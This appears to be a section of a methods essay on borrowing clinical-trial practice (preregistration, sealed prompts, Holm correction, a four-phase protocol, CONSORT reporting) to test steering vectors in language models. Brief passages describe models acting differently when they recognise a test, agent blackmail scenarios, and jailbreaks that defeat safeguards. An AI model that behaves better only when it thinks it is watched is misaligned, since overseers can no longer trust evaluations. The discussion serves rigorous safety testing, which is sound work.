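One remedy is a sealed test set, held by someone outside the project who releases the prompts only after receiving the finished vector, its settings and the scoring code. Luo and colleagues sealed their own data, and they report that one file's access record became invalid because something read the file. Having an outsider hold the data would require less trust. Each release uses up a test set, so that person needs a supply of them. A program can easily generate new determinant problems of the kind Agarwal and colleagues studied,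 with exact answers. New false claims take more work because someone has to write and check each one.

An outside team could also run the whole experiment and agree beforehand to publish the result. If the team writes its own scoring code and inspects what the model receives, it may catch a fault like the one in Xu and Chen's harness. An outside experiment costs more, and for a closed model it requires the developer's cooperation.

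The best protection against private runs is to plan the test for a model that doesn't exist yet. Xu and Chen cite Thomas and colleagues, who confirm their findings on the first eligible model released after they fix the plan, so nobody outside the company that makes the model could have tried the experiment earlier. For steering, the plan has to specify how to choose the layer and strength, because the right values differ between models. A failure would also be hard to interpret, since the vector might work on the old model but not on the new one.

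Full logs of runs help readers judge how many attempts came before a success. Luo and colleagues list their aborted and superseded runs and keep them separate from the final results. But a researcher can leave runs out of a log, so records from a cloud provider would be stronger evidence, though they wouldn't show what someone ran on a computer at home.

For an ordinary paper, registering the analysis with an outside registry and having a colleague hold back new prompts would take little effort and remove most of the problem. If a developer wants to rely on an intervention for safety, an outside team should run the decisive test.

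### Correcting for several endpoints

A fixed plan can still allow too many chances to succeed. With three independent endpoints and a 5 per cent threshold for each, a worthless vector has a 14 per cent chance of improving at least one. The Holm correction keeps that chance at or below 5 per cent. It multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. Luo and colleagues compared their vector's average effect with three kinds of sham:

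| Sham | Original p | Multiplied by | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1/321 = 0.0031 | 3 | 0.0093 |
| Random in main subspace | 1/321 = 0.0031 | 2 | 0.0093 |
| Shuffled labels | 5/321 = 0.0156 | 1 | 0.0156 |

Doubling the second p-value gives 0.0062, so the Holm correction raises it to 0.0093 to match the first. Only the shuffled comparison does not meet the preset threshold of 0.01.

The method works because, if none of the m effects is real, the chance that any p-value falls below α/m is at most m × (α/m) = α. If the smallest p-value passes and its effect is real, at most m − 1 of the effects are not real, so the next smallest p-value only has to fall below the looser threshold α/(m − 1). The simpler Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by m, which would have raised the last value in the table to 0.047.

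A vector that has to pass every test needs no correction for multiple testing, as with the safety margins. Luo and colleagues required a win against every kind of sham, so they could have compared each uncorrected p-value with 0.01. The verdict would have been the same, but 100 shams of each kind would have been just enough to make a pass possible, since the smallest possible p-value would have been 1/101, slightly below 0.01.

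*Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of language models trained on a child-sized amount of text, does not correct for multiple comparisons across its four preregistered hypotheses because each concerns a different prediction. That is reasonable if readers judge each result separately, but not if support for any one hypothesis would count as success for the whole study.

### Exploratory results

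A researcher who fixes the plan in advance can still look for surprises, as long as the paper labels those analyses exploratory. In their third study, Xu and Chen labeled 20 of the 40 endpoints confirmatory, 10 descriptive and 10 exploratory. They had required at least 1,000 test questions for a confirmatory benchmark. One candidate had only 977, so they ran it as exploratory.

Labeling findings as exploratory matters most when the main hypotheses fail. *Not One Belief* (2026) preregistered two predictions about how language models respond to misleading persuasion. The first was that the models would state higher confidence afterwards, but their stated confidence fell. The second also missed its preset criteria. The paper reports both failures and labels nearly everything else exploratory, including the observation that replaced the original hypotheses. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry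 More Holonomy?* (2026), a preregistered study of the geometry of Gemma's internal features, also reports that its result was the opposite of what it predicted.

Exploratory findings can be the most useful part of a paper. Luo and colleagues made their discovery about shuffled shams after the verdict, but anyone can reproduce it from the saved random seed, and it gives other researchers a reason to check their own shams. To confirm Luo and colleagues' estimates of how a sham's effect grows with its cosine, another team could choose vectors at fixed cosines in advance and measure their effects on new prompts in a different model.

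## What would a full trial involve, and where does the comparison with drugs fail?

A full trial of the vector against false claims would take about 460,000 generated replies, more than half of them to show that the vector does no unacceptable harm. One graphics processor could generate them in about a day, but collecting enough different prompts would take much longer. The comparison with drugs works well when a developer wants to know whether a fix works in one particular model, but badly for claims about the next model or when users are trying to defeat the fix.

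### A protocol in four phases

The protocol reuses the invented figures from earlier examples, including the usable range of 4.6 to 6.9 and the margins for three protected behaviours.

| Phase | Prompts | Arms | Passes if | Stops early if | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 50 false claims, 50 ordinary requests | Vector at 4 layers and 8 or more strengths; 5 random vectors; no vector | Some strength gives 60% corrections and 90% coherent replies | Under half the replies are coherent (skip higher strengths) | 9,100 |
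| II | 200 sealed facts, each with a wrong and a right user | Vector; 297 shams; prompt; no vector | At most 4 of the 99 shams of each kind do as well | A fifth sham of any kind does as well | 120,000 |
| III | 89,700 realistic messages | Vector; prompt; no vector | Corrections within 5 points of the prompt, losses within every safety margin | A loss clearly exceeds its margin at the quarter mark | 269,000 |
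| IV | 5,000 user messages a week for 12 weeks | Vector; the same messages rerun without it | Losses stay within the margins | A severe harm disappears on the rerun, or a loss exceeds its margin | 60,000 |

Phase I requires 9,100 replies, nearly four times the 2,400 outputs in Jung and colleagues' story-writing sweep. Running 100 prompts at 4 layers and 8 strengths produces 3,200 replies, and running them once without the vector adds 100. Three more strengths within the best layer's usable range add 300. Five random vectors at all 11 strengths add 5,500 (5 × 11 × 100).

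The researcher then fixes the intervention's layer and strength, and the scoring code. Xu and Chen recorded a hash of every script, and their analysis stops if any script has changed. The registration should also include a budget and a stopping rule, as the files for *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) do. In that study of models that repeat rejected suggestions, one run ended after 179 of about 2,484 planned calls because a shared account reached its spending limit. The researchers released those replies but didn't analyse them.

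Phase II has 297 shams: 99 random vectors, 99 random vectors from the main subspace, and 99 vectors made with shuffled labels. The real vector, a corrective prompt and no intervention bring the total to 300 arms. Each arm is tested on 400 prompts, giving 120,000 replies. The primary endpoint is the change in the share of correct replies, averaged over users who are wrong and users who are right, so a vector that only makes the model contradict people gains little. The corrective prompt checks that the test items can detect an improvement.

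If four shams of one kind do as well as the vector, the rank p-value is (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05. If a fifth does too, the vector can no longer pass, so the researcher can stop there without biasing the result. Half the shams should do as well as a vector that is no better than average, so such a vector would fail after about ten shams, or 4,000 replies. Matching the shams' off-target KL takes another 297 shams × 8 strengths × 64 unrelated prompts, or about 152,000 short runs, which don't need scoring.

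With their stricter threshold, Luo and colleagues needed about 1.5 million measurements for each of their positive controls on each model.

### Most of the cost is safety

Phase III has four main tests, and the vector must pass them all. If each has a 95 per cent chance of passing a good vector and the tests are independent, the vector will pass all four 81 per cent of the time. The number of prompts is then

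n = (1.96 + 1.645)² × v / M² ≈ 13v / M²

where M is the margin and v is the share of prompts on which the two arms get different marks. The formula assumes that the arms are truly equal, so that the differences go both ways equally often.

| Test | v | M, in points | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting false claims, vector against prompt | 25% | 5 | 1,300 |
| Not contradicting users who are right | 1% | 0.42 | 7,400 |
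| Answering harmless requests | 1% | 0.19 | 36,000 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 1% | 0.17 | 45,000 |

The total is 89,700 prompts, or about 269,000 replies in three arms. The last three tests compare the vector with the unmodified model and account for nearly 99 per cent of the prompts. The model with the vector must also correct more false claims than the unmodified model, because the margins were chosen relative to that benefit.

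Finding 45,000 different harmful requests would be hard, given that the StrongREJECT benchmark has 313. Paraphrases can't make up the difference because they aren't independent. It would be better to make the vector act less often. If a gate reduces the share of changed marks from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, each safety test needs about a tenth as many prompts, though an exact test would need somewhat more with so few changes. Proving a narrow fix safe therefore takes far fewer prompts than proving a broad one safe. A developer who still can't find enough prompts has to accept a wider margin and disclose it.

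People should score the false-claim replies. Two raters who each score 3,900 replies, at half a minute per reply, need 65 hours in total. A judge model can score the rest if its scores match people's closely enough in every arm.

Phase IV can't replace the safety tests because it may include too few harmful requests. If one message in a thousand is a harmful request, 60,000 messages contain about 60 of them. Even with no failures in those 60, the failure rate on harmful requests could still be as high as 3/60, or 5 per cent. The developer should therefore also rerun messages that a filter has flagged as dangerous.

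At 200 tokens a reply, the whole trial generates about 92 million tokens. If one processor can generate 2,000 tokens a second with a small model, that takes about 13 hours. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, a blog post by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, gives average durations of 1.6, 2.9 and 3.8 years for the first three phases of drug trials, and typical costs of $4 million, $13 million and $20 million per trial.

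Estimating the cost beforehand also shows whether a trial is worth starting. Pinto registered a full plan for an experiment on agents but didn't run it, because the affordable version was too small to reach a verdict under the registered criteria.

### Reporting standards

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that every report of a randomised trial should contain, including the registration, the reasoning behind the sample size, who was blinded, changes made after the trial began, and all harms in each group. This edition added items on how investigators looked for harms and how patients actually received the treatment. CONSORT covers only reporting, so the report of a badly designed trial can satisfy every item.

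Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete reports on 25 of 27 items, but those journals may have been more careful anyway.

Much of the CONSORT list also applies to models. Researchers don't need the items on generating and concealing a random allocation if they run every prompt through every arm. Instead of a diagram of how many patients dropped out, they would report how many replies they discarded as incoherent. With that count, readers would have seen that one of Pinto's midpoints was based on two remaining replies. CONSORT also has extensions for dose-finding studies, crossover trials and trials on a single patient, which fit models better than the main list does.

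*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological risks, already refers researchers to CONSORT for studies of how much a model improves people's performance, because AI evaluation has no standards of its own for such studies. It also refers them to SPIRIT, the matching guideline for trial protocols. Both guidelines need little adaptation here, since the participants are people, who differ, drop out and can't be reset and tested again.

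Ciaperoni and colleagues propose ten requirements for explaining why an update changed a model's behaviour. These include using the same prompts before and after the update, repeating the analysis with paraphrases, using a placebo, finding where in the model the change occurred, and testing that location by intervening on it. The researchers also provide a completed "transition report" on their model trained on bad medical advice, and want companies to produce one before releasing any major update.

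Their example shows why CONSORT's items on outcomes and harms are needed too. The transition report recommends steering at one layer, with a strength of 15, as a possible remedy. It says that the model's advice became safer, but it doesn't give a success rate, compare the steering with a sham, or say whether the steering had side effects.

The closest thing to a checklist for steering is Yuan and Vlachos's *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They studied a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that never recognised contradictions. A vector seemed to fix this completely when they applied it only to questions the model got wrong. On questions the model had been getting right, the vector cut accuracy from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent, because the model now reported contradictions where there were none. On three other reasoning tests, raising the logit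 of the word "contradiction" gave the same accuracy as the vector.

| | CONSORT 2025 | Ciaperoni and colleagues | Yuan and Vlachos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registration | Yes | No | No |
| Reasoning behind sample size | Yes | No | No |
| Blinding | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison | Full details of the comparator | Placebo training | Raising the answer's logit directly |
| Harms | All, in every group | Little damage from proposed remedies | Tasks the model already did well |
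| Inner workings | No | Location of the change, with causal tests | Overlap with the directions for answer words |

Yuan and Vlachos's checklist doesn't require testing an intervention at several strengths, but their own paper shows why it should. They write that no strength fixes the fault without ruining correct answers, but their table shows perfect accuracy from 0.25 to 1.0 and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength they chose for the audit.

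In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that any paper making a causal claim about a model's internals should list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and say what would change if it were false. CONSORT has no such requirement. For the false-claims vector, one assumption is that the two sets of replies differ only in whether they correct the user. Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section on such assumptions, but the coders read only abstracts, where no such section could appear. Their smaller audit is better evidence because it searched the main text of ten papers. It also found no such section.

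No registry for internal interventions seems to exist. Researchers can use a general registry with a template for AI experiments, such as the one in Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), or the protocol in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues. Vaccaro's template covers exact model versions, full prompts, the judge's instructions and how many variants the researcher tried first. Few researchers seem to register evaluations at all. According to *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, a funding pitch for a registration tool, a survey of 635 benchmarks found no recorded preregistrations.

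### "Just run it again"

Researchers can copy a model and rerun it without lasting harm, so they can drop washout periods, randomisation between prompts, and most interim safety reviews before release. Vaccaro quotes economists who doubt that preregistration helps when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

The low cost of testing models also makes it easier to search for a lucky result. Vaccaro used 2,430 combinations of model, prompt wording, question and analysis to test whether irrelevant numbers pull language models' estimates towards them, as they do with people. The results ranged from a strong pull towards the numbers to a strong push away from them, so a researcher could have chosen a combination that showed either effect.

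Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because anyone who reruns it gets the same chosen result. New prompts remain the better safeguard.

### The model may be gone before the trial ends

A drug stays the same molecule for decades, but developers may replace a model within months. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best model available at the time of each test. The median gap was about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It was only a third as large among the 746 papers that gave their test dates, so estimated dates may account for much of the overall figure. Even so, if a trial took years, few people would usually still be using the model by the time it ended.

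The trial above takes weeks, but most of that time goes into prompts that the researcher can reuse. The vector will probably not work in a new model, because activations have different meanings under new weights. The researcher can instead register the procedure for building and tuning a new vector.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) use the rapid replacement of models as a safeguard against p-hacking by running a registered analysis plan on the next suitable model. They tried 11 analysis setups on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect to find. When a setup produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 74 per cent of cases for one task and 73 per cent for the other.

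Luck could account for much of this. In one task, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries, and a setup counted as producing a false effect if it favoured the second day at least 53 times. Coin tosses would reach that threshold 31 per cent of the time, so a setup that reached it by luck would fail on the next model 69 per cent of the time, even if the models were identical. New prompts on the same model would also expose lucky results, so the main reason to wait for a new model is still to rule out private runs.

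### Each model is one patient

Human patients share most of their biology, so the results of a trial on 3,000 of them help predict how the next patient will respond. AI models differ in architecture, size and training data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that researchers can claim a causal effect carries over to a new setting only if they can justify this given the differences between the settings.

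This is a serious objection to claims about models in general. But a developer usually wants to know about one model, and all copies of that model are identical, unlike patients. The right medical counterpart is a trial on a single patient, in which researchers switch the treatment on and off many times. To support a broader claim, researchers can run a series of such trials. Agarwal and colleagues fixed a separate plan for each of their five models before that model's final test, and used what they learned from earlier models to set sensible pass marks for later ones.

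Successful transfer can also mean less than it seems to. Yuan and Vlachos fitted a linear map from a Llama model's activations to a Qwen model's and used it to move their vector across. Qwen's accuracy rose from 6.2 to 96.6 per cent, but the vector apparently worked by pushing the model towards one answer word.

### Exploration would suffer

Most ideas about a model's internals are wrong, and researchers find the good ones by trying many things quickly. If they had to register every attempt, they would try fewer. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, on a statistics blog, makes the related point that choosing the type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive when the aim is prediction rather than explanation. Checklists can also become a formality, a risk that Lin and Liu acknowledge for their own proposal.

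Researchers shouldn't have to run a full trial of every vector, just as medicine doesn't require a phase III trial of every molecule in a test tube. They can explore freely, report roughly how many things they tried, and register only the test meant to settle the question. Vaccaro also allows plans in stages, with rules such as "if accuracy in the pilot is above 90 per cent, use harder questions", which keeps some flexibility without letting researchers invent the rule after seeing the result.

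### Models that recognise tests

Patients may behave differently because they are in a trial, but measuring a tumour doesn't shrink it. A model's whole response can depend on whether the prompt looks like a test. The unmodified model might carefully correct false claims in a list of test questions but leave them uncorrected in ordinary chat. The vector would then improve little in the trial, even though it would benefit users.

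Using real messages largely solves the problem for everyday behaviour. The researcher can compare how often the unmodified model corrects users in test prompts and in logged conversations of similar difficulty. If the rates differ widely, the test prompts may be unreliable. For rare and dangerous behaviour, such as blackmail by an agent, developers can't wait for real cases and have to invent scenarios. Using vectors to hide the test from the model causes the problems already seen with Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5. No clinical method fixes this, so a good result in such a trial is weaker evidence than the same result in a trial of how often the model corrects users.

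### Users who try to defeat the fix

Drug trials measure what happens when patients take a medicine more or less as intended. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* points out that these trials aren't designed to find out whether someone could turn the drug into a weapon. But many safeguards in AI models exist to stop people who keep trying to get around them until something works.

The post suggests applying the same statistics to attackers. If 3,000 independent teams with a given budget all fail to get dangerous help from a model, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such teams would succeed. At a million dollars per team, the test would cost about 3 billion dollars.

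Testing a safeguard with separate teams of attackers works only if the teams resemble real attackers and real attackers also work separately. But one person can find a jailbreak and post it for everyone else. A low average failure rate is good evidence about ordinary users, but a safeguard against misuse also needs testing by skilled people who know how it works and try to break it.

### How much rigour for which claim?

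| Claim | What it needs | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory paper: a vector seems to reduce agreement | Phase I with a prompt arm, an account of what else was tried, and the label "exploratory" | About 9,200 |
| Published claim of a fix | Phases I and II, registered, with sealed prompts; then vector, prompt and no vector on 1,300 new false claims | About 133,000 |
| Deployed safeguard | All four phases, with an outside team running phase III, and separate attempts to break it | About 458,000, plus the attacks |

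Before publishing the claim, the researcher also has to screen broadly for side effects, but doesn't have to prove that every loss is within a tight margin unless the paper calls the fix safe to deploy. To claim that the method works in models generally, the researcher has to repeat the test on several unrelated models.

A developer who updates a model after deploying a safeguard on it should go back to phase I, even if the old vector still seems to work. The prompts, shams and scoring code already exist, so the second trial should take much less work than the first.
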